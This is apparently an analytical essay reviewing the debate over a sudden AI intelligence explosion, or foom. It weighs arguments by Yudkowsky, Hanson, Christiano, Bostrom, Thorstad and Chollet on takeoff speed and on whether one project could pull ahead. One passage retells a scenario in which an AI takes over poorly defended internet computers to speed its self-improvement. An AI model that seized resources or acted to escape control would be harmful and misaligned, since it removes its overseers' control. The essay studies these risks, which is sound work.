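A subtler argument is based on the brain's energy use, about 20 percent of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets an animal do the same thinking with less brain tissue. If extra thinking is worth little, the brain should evolve to be smaller, freeing energy for something else, such as the immune system. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so better mental algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting.

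Selection may have concentrated on brains only recently, in which case the last steps took far more evolutionary effort than the dates suggest. Yudkowsky accepts that this probably happened to some extent, but he thinks the mathematics of mutation limits how far returns can have fallen. A mutation that gives its carriers an advantage of s has only about a 2s chance of spreading through the whole species, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so in a population of N. With an advantage of 3 percent and a population of 500,000, the chance is about 6 percent and the spread takes about 875 generations. If each improvement to the brain had brought only a tiny advantage, few would have spread. He concedes that this reasoning has a gap, since mates may have preferred whoever was slightly wittier, and small gains in intelligence may then have brought unusually large gains in offspring.

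Another objection is that only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to wonder about it, so its evolution may have been a fluke. Yudkowsky answers with an analogy. Suppose many lockpickers each have five hours to open five locks, and each lock usually takes far longer than that. The lucky few who succeed will tend to have spent about an hour on each lock, even if some locks are much harder than others. Steps that evolution could pass only by luck should likewise be far apart in the Earth's history. The few million years between apes and humans therefore probably didn't include such a step, though some earlier step may have been a fluke.

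Humans may also have pulled ahead mainly because language let them accumulate knowledge. This is close to Hanson's view, and it would make the leap a one-time gain. Yudkowsky replies that humans may only barely have this ability, since they pass on skills slowly through speech, while AI systems could copy skills directly. He grants that the first 1 percent of this ability could be worth more than the other 99 percent.

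All of this evidence comes from below the human level. Yudkowsky extends it upward by arguing that we know of no reason why building minds would become sharply harder just above that level. Most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, which hardly suggests that the human brain is near the limits of design. This is a good argument against a ceiling at the human level, but it doesn't give a value for r. Yudkowsky himself says that brain size reveals very little about how large the returns are.

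### Christiano's reply

Christiano answered the evolution argument in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds. He pointed out that evolution was selecting chimpanzees for leaving descendants, which depended mostly on skills other than inventing technology, doing science or passing on culture. A small change that would have made them much better inventors could therefore go unused for millions of years, and once selection began to favour such changes, progress could be very quick. Humans are also better than chimpanzees at the things chimpanzees evolved to do, but by a much smaller margin.

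AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful all along. If an easy change would greatly improve an AI at science or programming, someone will probably find it early, while the systems are still weak. A delivery company may be able to double the top speed of its vans with a simple change, because nobody there has ever cared about top speed. AI developers are more like a racing team, which has already made all the simple changes.

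In a 2021 written exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky replied that evolution did not select humans for nuclear engineering either. It selected them for things like chipping hand axes and outwitting one another, yet the resulting brain was general enough for chemistry, metallurgy and physics with little further genetic change. He takes this as evidence of a deep kind of generality that unlocks many abilities together. He agreed that the path should look at least somewhat different when developers aim for generality, but thought AI systems at the time had only a shallow form of it. On this view, a lab could spend years making its systems more useful and still reach the deep form suddenly.

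Christiano's reply considerably weakens the evolution argument. The evidence that nothing blocked the path from apes to humans still stands, but he gives a good reason not to expect the same jump in AI. General-purpose models have since improved at many subjects together over a long series of releases, which fits his account better than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky can still say that the important threshold lies ahead, though it is hard to see what evidence other than the jump itself would show this.

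### Sudden insights and spare hardware

Yudkowsky expects progress to come in leaps even without a threshold like the one he sees in evolution. One source of leaps is insight, which he defines in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) as knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, such as Newton's calculus. In his view, EURISKO had no insights and so searched blindly. He expects the biggest leap when an AI can do AI theory itself, so that it could rewrite the field's standard textbook as well as its own program. But he also observes that insights don't repeat. Nobody can redo Newton's work and get a calculus twice as powerful. Insight is therefore a much stronger reason to expect jumps of unpredictable size than to expect the jumps to continue.

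Spare hardware, or "overhang", is existing computing power that better software could use. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make its planned improvements. It then rents far more computing power, or takes over poorly defended computers on the internet. Even if 10,000 times the hardware makes it only ten times as fast at improving itself, the fifty years shrink to five. Each improvement also now runs on 10,000 times as many processors, so it helps more in finding the next one. Self-improvement could therefore go from slow to fast without any new idea.

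Yudkowsky suspects that the computing power needed to rival humanity is smaller than it looks. Counting every neuron in seven billion people gives about 10^26 operations per second. But most people are not scientists, and scientists sleep, spend decades learning what others already know, and communicate slowly through speech. He guesses that a moderately well-funded project could buy enough computing power to effectively match humanity on the problems that matter. The guess rests on a rough estimate, but he says it has a lot to do with why he believes in foom.

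Yudkowsky also thinks the AI could start well below Good's ultraintelligent machine. Natural selection has no understanding of computer science, yet it produced humans after perhaps 10^30 to 10^40 organisms. An AI less clever than human programmers might compensate by testing many more ideas. His upper bound on the ability the AI would need at the start is that of the mathematician John von Neumann, running faster and in parallel. He reasons that if such an AI could not build anything better than itself, human researchers could not either.

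### Why one project would get ahead

Countries also use knowledge to produce more knowledge, but the leading country doesn't pull far ahead of the rest, because knowledge spreads between them. When Yudkowsky wrote, China's economy was growing by about 8 percent a year and Australia's by 3 percent, largely because China could import knowledge developed elsewhere. Our ancestors did pull far ahead of chimpanzees, which couldn't copy human genes. Whether one AI project could do the same therefore depends heavily on whether other projects can copy its improvements.

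Yudkowsky expects improvements to stay within the project that made them if there are few leading projects, they keep their research secret, and their systems differ so much that an improvement to one is useless to another. Faster progress also turns a given lead in time into a larger lead in ability. A seven-day lead is an advantage of about 5 percent if ability doubles every three months, but a factor of 128 if it doubles every day. He also gives an extreme example, which he doesn't believe himself, in which a simple trick produces superintelligence within five seconds. No rival is likely to find the same trick in that time.

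A successful firm also reinvests its profits, but mostly by hiring more people with the same kind of brain. It cannot copy its best researcher or join a thousand researchers into one mind that has read every paper in a field. Yudkowsky thinks an AI could use extra hardware as a single system with one set of goals, and so avoid much of the waste in human organisations. This advantage mostly disappears if large AI systems have to split into parts with their own aims, as the people in a company do.

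He also describes the opposite case, in which many similar AI systems trade improvements and laggards catch up. He came to take it more seriously because of the success of open-source chess programs, which improved faster when their developers shared ideas. He still leans toward a single winner, mainly because he expects very large returns on self-improvement, so his case for a local takeoff depends heavily on his case for a fast one.

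### Chalmers and Bostrom

The philosopher David Chalmers states the argument more formally. He uses "AI" to mean human-level AI, "AI+" to mean AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" to mean superintelligence. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. The last step relies on his proportionality thesis, that design ability rises in proportion to intelligence. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, so the thesis has to hold over many generations of AI systems.

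Chalmers thinks that a 10 percent gain in ability would probably produce a next generation more than 10 percent better. As evidence, he compares Alan Turing with an average person, saying that a fairly small difference in design ability made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and yet much worse at designing computers, so intelligence and design ability are not the same. Both objections seem right. The comparison shows that a gain in ability can lead to a large improvement once, but not that such improvements will continue.

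Nick Bostrom's version, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-adjusted design effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit. Suppose the AI supplies design effort in proportion to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is constant, dI/dt is proportional to I, and growth is exponential. Bostrom gets an explosion by assuming that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, which makes dI/dt proportional to I², or p = 2.

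His worked figures, as Thorstad reports them, are a first doubling in 7.5 months, a thousandfold gain in 17.9 months and a singularity at 18 months. They follow if human researchers alone would double the system every 18 months, and the AI starts out contributing as much as they do. If I starts at 1, the equation is

dI/dt = a × (1 + I) × I

where the 1 stands for the humans' constant effort and a is ln 2 divided by 18 months. It may sound extravagant to assume that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, but it means only that every doubling takes the same effort as the last.

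Thorstad doubts even that. Bostrom's evidence is that AI systems had been doubling in capacity about every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant, because keeping Moore's law going took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971, and he concludes that recalcitrance has been rising. But Bostrom defines recalcitrance as the effort needed for each added unit of intelligence. A capacity that doubles every two years grows about three-million-fold in those 43 years, so the research needed per added unit of capacity fell more than a hundred-thousand-fold. Whether recalcitrance rose therefore depends, again, on how one measures intelligence. It rose only if one unit of intelligence corresponds to a doubling of capacity, and in that case Bostrom's equation gives no explosion.

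Bostrom also lists ways progress could suddenly become easy. Engineers might rapidly tune the first working emulation of a brain, or an AI might read the whole Library of Congress or run on more hardware. Thorstad finds these improvements plausible but sees no reason they would continue all the way to superintelligence. Humanity, for example, already has the Library of Congress. Bostrom also suggests that one clever software insight might be enough, or that an AI might cross some threshold of general reasoning. These suggestions seem to Thorstad to restate the hope of a sudden takeoff without giving evidence for it.

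### Thorstad's five objections

Thorstad's wider case against the intelligence explosion has five parts. The first is that the burden of proof falls on anyone who predicts sustained acceleration, because rapid growth often stops. A well-known 1960 model, fitted to accelerating population growth, projected that world population would become infinite in 2026. In the 2019 projections that Thorstad cites, the United Nations instead expected population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. This objection lowers the starting probability of the whole argument rather than challenging a particular premise. A defender can answer that long runs of growth are normal in computing. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about 25 doublings. That is a precedent for sustained growth, but not for doubling times that keep getting shorter.

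Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find, which counts against both the proportionality thesis and low recalcitrance. He attributes this to the problems rather than the researchers, so replacing humans with AI would not remove it. But it need not prevent an explosion, because a growing supply of artificial researchers can more than make up for it. He acknowledges that many models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns. The dispute is therefore over whether the growth in researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and knowing that ideas get harder to find isn't enough to settle it.

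Bottlenecks threaten the claim that a takeoff would be fast. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth stays as slow as before, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. Yudkowsky would reply that an intelligent agent, unlike a pile of uranium, looks for ways around obstacles. That reply works for some obstacles, such as slow software. It is less convincing for mining, power stations and factories, which Thorstad says nobody could make thousands of times more efficient overnight. Even so, a tenfold speed-up in AI research would be an enormous change, though it would fall short of foom.

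Thorstad's fourth reason for doubt is physical limits. The transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These limits count against scenarios in which hardware keeps improving, but much less against a software intelligence explosion, which uses existing chips. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky accepts that physics sets limits but argues that they don't affect his prediction if they are far above the level of human brains, so Thorstad's objection works only if the limits are also low.

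The objection from measured performance is the most interesting because, if it is right, even exponential growth in computing power would bring only modest results. Thorstad cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, in which exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains. He adds that if intelligence had grown as fast as transistor counts, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, and he asks what that could mean.

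Part of the answer is that some of these scales, such as the Elo rating in chess, are logarithmic. Yudkowsky also thinks such results come from crude methods. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched through enormous numbers of moves, while Kasparov relied on patterns. Brains also became much more capable without growing exponentially larger. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of artificial researchers can keep doubling whatever happens to each one's intelligence. The growth equation can therefore still hold, but the argument for superintelligence has a gap, because a million competent researchers might not be able to design a mind far more intelligent than their own.

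Thorstad concludes that Chalmers and Bostrom have not given enough reason to expect an explosion. This seems right about Bostrom's fast takeoff. Thorstad's argument is less effective against the weaker claim that AI progress could accelerate for several doublings and then slow down, because most of his objections are reasons to think growth will slow *eventually*, which almost everyone accepts.

### What changes when AI is trained and not written

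In 2008 many people in Yudkowsky's circle imagined a "seed AI", a program designed from the start to understand and rewrite its own code. Much of this discussion took place on the forum LessWrong, where the entry *Recursive self improvement* said that self-improvement would be harder for neural networks than for a seed AI. But the most capable systems turned out to be neural networks. Their code is fairly short, but nobody fully understands the numbers that training produces.

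A commenter on *Hard Takeoff* anticipated this, arguing that a working AI's code would be small and already well optimised, while its mind would consist of a vast number of learned values too complicated for it to redesign. The AI could still build a better successor, but it might not be able to improve itself. The feedback loop would still work, because an AI can improve its successors without rewriting itself. But the loop depends on research and training, and a major training run takes months. A foom within hours would need large improvements that don't require such a run.

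The argument from spare hardware has held up worse. Yudkowsky believed that computers had advanced far beyond AI theory and that a midsize cluster might be enough for superhuman thinking. The leading developers now train their models on some of the largest clusters in the world, so such a model could hardly find 10,000 times as much computing power to rent or steal. Some overhang remains, because the chips that trained a model can then run a great many copies of it, and a more efficient algorithm would make all of those chips more productive.

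Yudkowsky also guessed that humans write programs as badly as a person without a visual cortex would paint, so an AI built for the task would be far better at it than we are. In practice, models learned to program largely from code that people had written. They improved at programming alongside other tasks, and were mediocre but useful for a long time. Christiano has argued that this makes a sudden takeoff less likely, because AI that helps researchers somewhat speeds up research a little before better AI speeds it up a lot.

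Protein folding has also developed differently from Yudkowsky's example. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory experiments could. It was a specialised system that did not improve itself, and its success did not lead to molecular machines. Yudkowsky offered protein folding only as an example of how an AI might gain physical power, so this does not refute his fourth requirement, but it does show that solving the prediction problem is not enough to meet it.

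Other evidence supports Yudkowsky. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program, learned Go by playing against itself, without any records of human games, and soon surpassed every human player. Yudkowsky pointed out that computers had gone from never beating a professional to playing far better than any human in about two years, without any recursive self-improvement. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, which AI research mostly lacks, but the example supports his belief that human skill is not close to a ceiling and that accumulated human knowledge may be less of an advantage than it seems.

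Trained models have a mixed effect on a single project's prospects. Yudkowsky expected AI designs to be so different that improvements would not transfer, but the leading systems are now similar enough for one laboratory to use another's ideas. However, training them costs so much that few organisations can compete, and the leaders keep many of their methods secret. Ord adds that if AI-driven research brings larger gains with each new model, a rival a few months behind will fall further behind in ability, which makes it more likely that one project wins outright.

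## The argument that a sudden local takeoff is unlikely at any time

Robin Hanson, who worked in AI research for nine years before he became an economist, agrees with Yudkowsky that machines will probably become better than people at almost every mental task, and that the world economy may then grow much faster. But he doubts that one small project could get there and leave everybody else hopelessly behind. In 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Hanson restated his doubts in a blog post called "I Still Don't Get Foom". He calls foom a "local explosion", in which one machine, built with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, goes within a few weeks from usually losing to a single person with ordinary tools to being able to take over the world.

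### The argument step by step

Hanson has made his case in many places, among them the 2008 debate, his book *The Age of Em* and an interview with Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was looking into the risks of AI. The foundation's notes appeared as *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016). Pieced together, the argument goes like this:

1. Intelligence is ability at mental tasks, averaged over a very wide range of them.
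2. Ability across such a wide range comes from thousands of separate tools, skills and pieces of knowledge.
3. People improve systems of this kind mostly through many small innovations, each of which helps with only a few tasks.
4. Projects buy, copy and trade these innovations, so each one depends on progress made elsewhere and soon loses any lead of its own.
5. To overtake the world, a small project would therefore have to innovate faster than everybody else combined, and do so without their help.
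6. No small team has ever done this by improving its own tools, so an AI project is very unlikely to do it.

Hanson argues that foom is unlikely because it needs several unusual things to happen together. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he wrote that very large single advances are rare, as are technologies that improve abilities across the board and powerful technologies that stay secret inside one project for long. To use made-up numbers, suppose each has a 1 in 20 chance and they are independent. The chance of all three is then 1 in 8,000. A commenter objected that the first two go together, because an AI able to improve itself would bring progress that was both broad and fast. If half of all very large advances were also broad, the chance would be 1 in 800. This tenfold difference shows why so much of the dispute is about whether a big advance in AI would also be broad.

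### Is "intelligence" a word like "better"?

In "The Betterness Explosion" (2011), Hanson imagined someone who discovers a general theory of betterness, uses it to become better at everything, including improving the theory, and ends up better than anyone else at business, politics and war. Nobody worries about this happening. "Better" just describes how well things suit us, and there is little reason to expect one theory that would improve health, jokes and armies alike. Hanson suspects that "intelligence" is the same kind of word. If it only sums up how well a mind does at many separate tasks, there is no single thing to improve.

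The comparison is a little unfair, because mental tasks have more in common with each other than the things people call "better" do. Learning from examples, for instance, is useful in both chemistry and law. People who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on others, and believers in foom often cite this as evidence for one underlying ability.

Hanson replies that a mind made of separate, specialized modules would show the same pattern. Suppose people's minds have 100 modules that vary in quality independently, and that each task uses a random 50 of them. Any two tasks will share about 25 modules, so people's scores on them will have a correlation of about 0.5. People who are good at one will tend to be good at the other, even though there is no general ability in this example. The test scores are therefore compatible with both views.

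The more modules a system has, the less one discovery can improve it. If a system has a thousand equally important parts, doubling the quality of one part raises the average by a tenth of a percent. Hanson told Open Philanthropy that this was the main reason he didn't expect a few more breakthroughs to produce human-level AI.

Open Philanthropy had a good answer, which was that a small number of insights could produce an AI that quickly *learns* to do better in many areas, even if the insights didn't improve performance in those areas directly. On this view, Hanson is right that intelligence needs thousands of parts, but the AI's learning method would create them, so people wouldn't have to make them one at a time.

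Hanson anticipated something like this in 2014. He doubted that anyone could specialise in learning in general, or that there was much useful theory about it left to find. He thought that to be much better at learning, a project would have to be much better at hundreds of particular kinds of learning.

### Firms, cities and nations

Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 debate began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to spend millions on improving them over many rounds, selling a few minor patents but keeping the main advances to itself. Once its costs are low enough to dominate most industries, it plans to enter them suddenly and more or less take over the world. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. He pointed out that tools have always helped people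 make better tools, and that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. In all of history, no more than three have been large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy much.

Hanson's real-life example was Engelbart's team, which set out to use its own tools to build better ones and by 1968 could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The case was about as favourable as anyone could design, yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubts that even seeing modern software in advance would have changed this. A tool needs thousands of small ideas as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

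Yudkowsky answers that Engelbart's tools could not invent further tools, and this is a real difference between them and an AI. An AI would still need thousands of small ideas, but it might supply them itself. Hanson keeps asking whether it could do so faster than the rest of the world. If better software makes it easier to write still better software, that should be nearly as true outside the project as inside it.

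In the same exchange, Hanson listed conditions that would widen or narrow the gap between the best competitor and the others. The gap is wider if quality depends on a few crucial choices, if earlier wins make later ones easier, or if the law stops competitors from sharing. It is narrower if information leaks, if competitors use the same standards, or if they buy parts from one another. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added that the gap is wider if the competitors' designs differ greatly or if a competitor's output quickly becomes an input to its own improvement. He said he focused mostly on this last condition and on earlier wins making later ones easier. Hanson replied that he couldn't see why earlier wins would help AI systems more than they help human teams with tools.

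*How different AGI software*, Hanson's post about DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, compares firms with nations. A firm can do very well with a small secret team, because one innovation can make a big difference to one product, but a nation that closed its borders would hurt itself badly, since it does thousands of things and needs ideas from abroad for nearly all of them. An AI with human-level ability at almost every economically useful task would do as wide a range of things as a nation, so Hanson expects it to improve steadily, as nations do.

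Simple arithmetic supports the nation analogy. If a firm's output typically swings by 20 percent a year for reasons unrelated to other firms, the combined output of 10,000 such firms will swing by only about 0.2 percent, because good and bad luck cancel out. But they cancel out only when the causes are separate, and a power cut that hits all 10,000 firms would lower their combined output. Similarly, if an AI's many abilities all come from one learning method, a better method could raise them all at once, and a very broad system could jump as suddenly as a narrow one. The analogy therefore assumes that an AI's abilities improve separately, which is part of what it is meant to show.

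Hanson also compares brains to cities, which work well because of a great mass of useful detail rather than a clever overall plan. The comparison may be fair, but unlike a city, a trained AI model can be copied as easily as any other file. Its owner, or a thief, could therefore put detail that took years to accumulate to work in thousands of places by the next day.

In Hanson's best-known analogy, someone in the year 1000 knows that "industry" is coming and that it involves iron and coal, but doesn't understand what it is. This person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry by himself and waving it in the town square until everyone bowed. In fact, industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places. Hanson told Open Philanthropy that Europe never gained a decisive advantage from the Industrial Revolution, because it had to trade with the rest of the world and its innovations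 spread. Yet European states conquered a large part of the world. The precedent counts against a takeover by a small team, but a few leading companies or countries could still dominate those without the technology.

### Why the date makes no difference

In 2014 Hanson guessed that software might rival human abilities "in centuries". Progress since then counts heavily against that guess, but he doesn't use it in his argument against a sudden local takeoff. He compares one project with the rest of the world at the same moment. Whether human-level AI arrives in 2030 or 2300, the project's rivals will have the tools of that year, including all the AI they can buy.

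Hanson thinks Bostrom overlooks this. Bostrom's graph of a takeoff has flat lines for the ability of a person with the usual technological aids and for that of humanity as a whole, while the AI project's curve rises steeply past both. The lines can stay flat only if the project shares nothing and the tools that others can buy hardly improve. If anything, a local explosion should be harder the later it comes, because a world already full of good AI is harder to overtake.

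Some of the evidence for the argument can go out of date. The passage from Hanson's *The Age of Em* that Muehlhauser (2016) quotes in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* gives fifteen reasons in one sentence. Several are claims about the first sixty years of AI research, such as that high-level design had made only a modest difference to performance, that new designs were increasingly rare, and that better algorithms seemed to follow from better hardware. Others would hold at any date if true, such as the claims that most economic progress does not come from basic research and that a few geniuses do not produce most research progress. One of Muehlhauser's readers complained that the works Hanson cites don't support his assertions nearly as strongly as he states them, and Muehlhauser agreed. Hanson also says the scenario reminds him of a comic book about a super-villain, but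 that comparison isn't evidence.

He makes one exception, for emulations of the human brain. An emulation that almost works isn't much use, so the last few corrections could bring a very sudden gain. This suggests that a technology is most likely to produce a jump when it is nearly worthless until it is complete. Trained AI models, by contrast, have been useful and on sale for years while still far from complete.

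### Architecture against content

Much of the 2008 debate was about whether an AI's ability depends mostly on architecture or mostly on content. Architecture is a system's overall design, including how it learns. Content is everything that fills the design, such as knowledge, skills and special-purpose parts. A small team with a better design could quickly get far ahead if architecture matters most, but if content matters most, the team needs what thousands of other people have built and will have to trade for it.

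Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo's victories in 2016 confirmed his view. Hanson answered that a Go program has about the same scope as an ordinary software product, and that small teams had often made big improvements to single products. To persuade him, someone would have to collect data on many software projects and show that some kind of AI research produces unusually large innovations that also apply unusually widely.

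A reader offered a small piece of such data, about a program that had recently beaten the best human player of the board game Arimaa. A paper listed the sources of the program's gain of about 400 rating points over the previous year. A couple of changes added about 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and many added only a little. This roughly fits the pattern Hanson describes, though the two largest changes still account for about two-fifths of the gain.

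AlphaGo Zero reopened the argument in 2017. It reached a superhuman level after only three days of playing against itself, and it was simpler than its predecessor, with one neural network instead of two and no hand-made features. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) stressed this speed. He also stressed that DeepMind had thrown away everything people had learned about Go over the centuries and the program had become stronger, and that one laboratory had done this without a market full of suppliers. He admitted that he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress.

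Hanson replied that computer science had always produced simple general tools with superhuman abilities, such as tools for sorting a list or fitting a line to data. He considered AlphaGo Zero a fine addition, but argued that people solve most real problems with complicated combinations of such tools, and that managing the complexity is usually the hard part. He did not expect a "last" tool that would make the complexity unnecessary. He granted that neither side could easily prove the other wrong.

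Both had a point, but AlphaGo Zero was weaker evidence than Yudkowsky suggested. Go's fixed rules and clear winner let a computer play millions of games against itself, but most of what people know about medicine or business comes from a world that no program can simulate so easily. Yudkowsky foresaw this objection and replied that humans had needed centuries to learn Go even though they knew the rules, so slow human learning is little evidence of how much experience a problem requires. His reply is a good reason not to assume that AI will learn slowly, but it doesn't show that an AI could learn medicine in three days.

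Later events favoured Hanson on secrecy. Yudkowsky had suggested that other groups might be unable to build such a program because they lacked Google's special chips or DeepMind's expertise. But DeepMind published its method, and in May 2018 Facebook released a free program based on it that won all its games against leading professionals.

### What general-purpose models add

Large language models are far better evidence than any Go program because they have the breadth that Hanson said was missing. They learn to predict text and can then write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models. A very simple design with a great deal of computing power had beaten many specialised programs at their own tasks.

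This seriously weakens Hanson's third step, that broad systems improve mostly through many small innovations. Language models may well contain thousands of distinct skills, as his second step requires, but a single learning process produced them, much as Open Philanthropy had suggested, and nobody wrote them one by one or bought them from suppliers. Yudkowsky says generality turned out to need even simpler architectures than he argued in 2008, though he adds that AI could therefore spend some time at interesting levels short of superintelligence.

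But content has mattered just as much. Language models acquired most of their abilities from an enormous amount of human writing, which records the accumulated skills that Yudkowsky had called "crap". The same design trained only on games of Go couldn't answer questions about law. Several rival companies have also built models of broadly similar ability and sell access to them, as Hanson expected AI developers to do.

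The history of the transformer, the design behind nearly all of these models, doesn't fit either man's account neatly. Google researchers introduced it in 2017. It was a large advance by the standards of the field, and it proved useful for text, images and proteins. Two of Hanson's three rare conditions, size and breadth, were therefore more or less met, and the commenter was right that they can go together. But Google published the design, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, so the third condition was not met and no local takeoff followed.

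On balance, these models support Yudkowsky's view of how general intelligence works and Hanson's view of how an industry builds it. Hanson's view matters more to the question of foom so far, but it is less secure than it used to be. He originally argued that a small team could not pull far ahead because broad ability required contributions from all over the economy. If one learning method can produce broad ability, a small team's lead depends much more on whether good methods leak, and a company can choose to publish less.

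### Whether Hanson has changed his mind

Hanson (2023), in *AI risk, again*, responded to the alarm that followed ChatGPT by restating his position on foom, the sudden local takeoff. As *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him, the scenario requires one venture to stumble on an extremely powerful innovation and to keep others from using it during the explosion. The new system must also be very good at coordinating its enormous operations, and it must be an agent with its own plans rather than a tool. Hanson knows of no case in which one tiny part of the world suddenly exterminated all the rest. He also notes that impressive demonstrations have set off fears of total automation about every thirty years since the 1930s.

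*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies that a superintelligence could build its own economy from scratch and would find coordination easy. Hanson answered in the comments that an AI becomes superintelligent only *after* it has foomed, so its superintelligence can't explain how it got through the early stages or why its owners failed to notice. This is a good reply to that version of the argument, but another commenter gave an explanation that doesn't need superintelligence. Developers have no reliable way to measure dangerous abilities during training, and they may carry on even if they do notice something.

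They also disagree about how to estimate the likelihood of a sudden change. Hanson bases his estimate on how often such changes have happened. His critic objects that we would predict what a 100-megaton bomb would do to New York from how bombs work, not from economic trends. Hanson answers that the critic offers no other basis for an estimate. Knowing the mechanism is better than extrapolating a trend, but people understand bombs far better than they understand self-improving AI, so history deserves more weight here than it would with a bomb.

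Hanson usually describes the probability of foom in words rather than numbers. Open Philanthropy's notes record him calling a hard takeoff "very unlikely". In the AlphaGo post, he wrote that the chance of a local foom "isn't zero" but that the idea had received too much attention for its importance. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said his view would be influenced by examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system, especially evidence of important design differences between human and primate brains. He defended his views again in a debate meant as a follow-up to the one in 2008.

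### Chollet on intelligence and its situation

In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, gave another argument that doesn't depend on a date. Hanson allows that AI might speed up the whole economy, but Chollet thinks there will be no explosion, local or global. According to Mind Matters (2018), he expects intelligence to keep growing linearly as civilisation advances.

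Chollet argues that intelligence can't exist apart from a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long, and children who grow up without human company never learn to speak properly. People with extremely high IQs don't take over the world, so a better brain can't bring much more power by itself. No individual has ever built an intelligence greater than their own. Civilisation as a whole may build one over centuries, but the resulting AI would be no more able than any one of us to build its successor alone. He adds that self-improving systems are everywhere, and that bottlenecks keep their progress steady.

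Chollet also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method of solving problems beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. He concludes that general intelligence does not exist. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was "profoundly annoyed" by this argument, because he considers the theorem trivial and useless for understanding the limits of AI.

Yudkowsky explained why in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Imagine predicting the tosses of a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, an old rule due to Laplace puts the chance of another head at

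(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of heads at one half before any tosses, five-sixths after four heads and no tails, and about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule works for a coin with any bias, so it is more general than a rule that always says 73 percent. It doesn't help if every possible sequence of tosses is equally likely, and the no-free-lunch theorem averages over worlds like that. Our world has patterns, and a mind that can find more kinds of pattern is more general in every sense that matters here. Yudkowsky's example is that humans can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't.

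He answers most of Chollet's other points in a similar way, by asking why they don't also prove that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees depend on their environment too, and the cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket. Differences between people are weak evidence of what is possible, because all human brains have nearly the same design and size. This seems right, and it refutes the argument from high IQs.

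The claim about civilisation is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky's counterexample is the chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who chose their moves together online. The match shows that human brains combine badly, so a single AI might outdo a thousand people with far less than their combined processing power. But Kasparov had studied chess theory that other people had built up over centuries, which is the kind of dependence Chollet means. AlphaGo Zero is a better counterexample, though it has the limits already described.

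Yudkowsky is more persuasive about bottlenecks. Chollet says that human brains were never an important bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but still have to use ordinary computers for their experiments, and he guesses that progress might be 50 times as fast. Even if that figure is wrong, it is hard to believe that the speed-up would make no difference. The world economy has also grown exponentially for a long time, which contradicts Chollet's claim that self-improving systems never do so in practice. Yudkowsky agrees that science has recently advanced at a roughly steady rate, but he blames this on human institutions.

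Chollet's essay therefore falls well short of showing that an explosion is impossible. But it does give reasons to expect that an AI would need experience of the world as well as a better brain. Yudkowsky accepts that some experience is necessary, but neither of them can say how much.

### Evans and colleagues on intelligence as social

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, a more recent essay in *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) start from a similar idea but reach a less sceptical conclusion. They think an intelligence explosion has already begun, and reject only the picture of a single giant mind that improves itself. In their view, earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of living and working together. Language let knowledge build up across generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that no member understood. A Sumerian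 scribe could keep the grain accounts without knowing what the system did for the economy. They expect AI to continue this pattern, with billions of people and far more AI agents forming something that grows "like a city".

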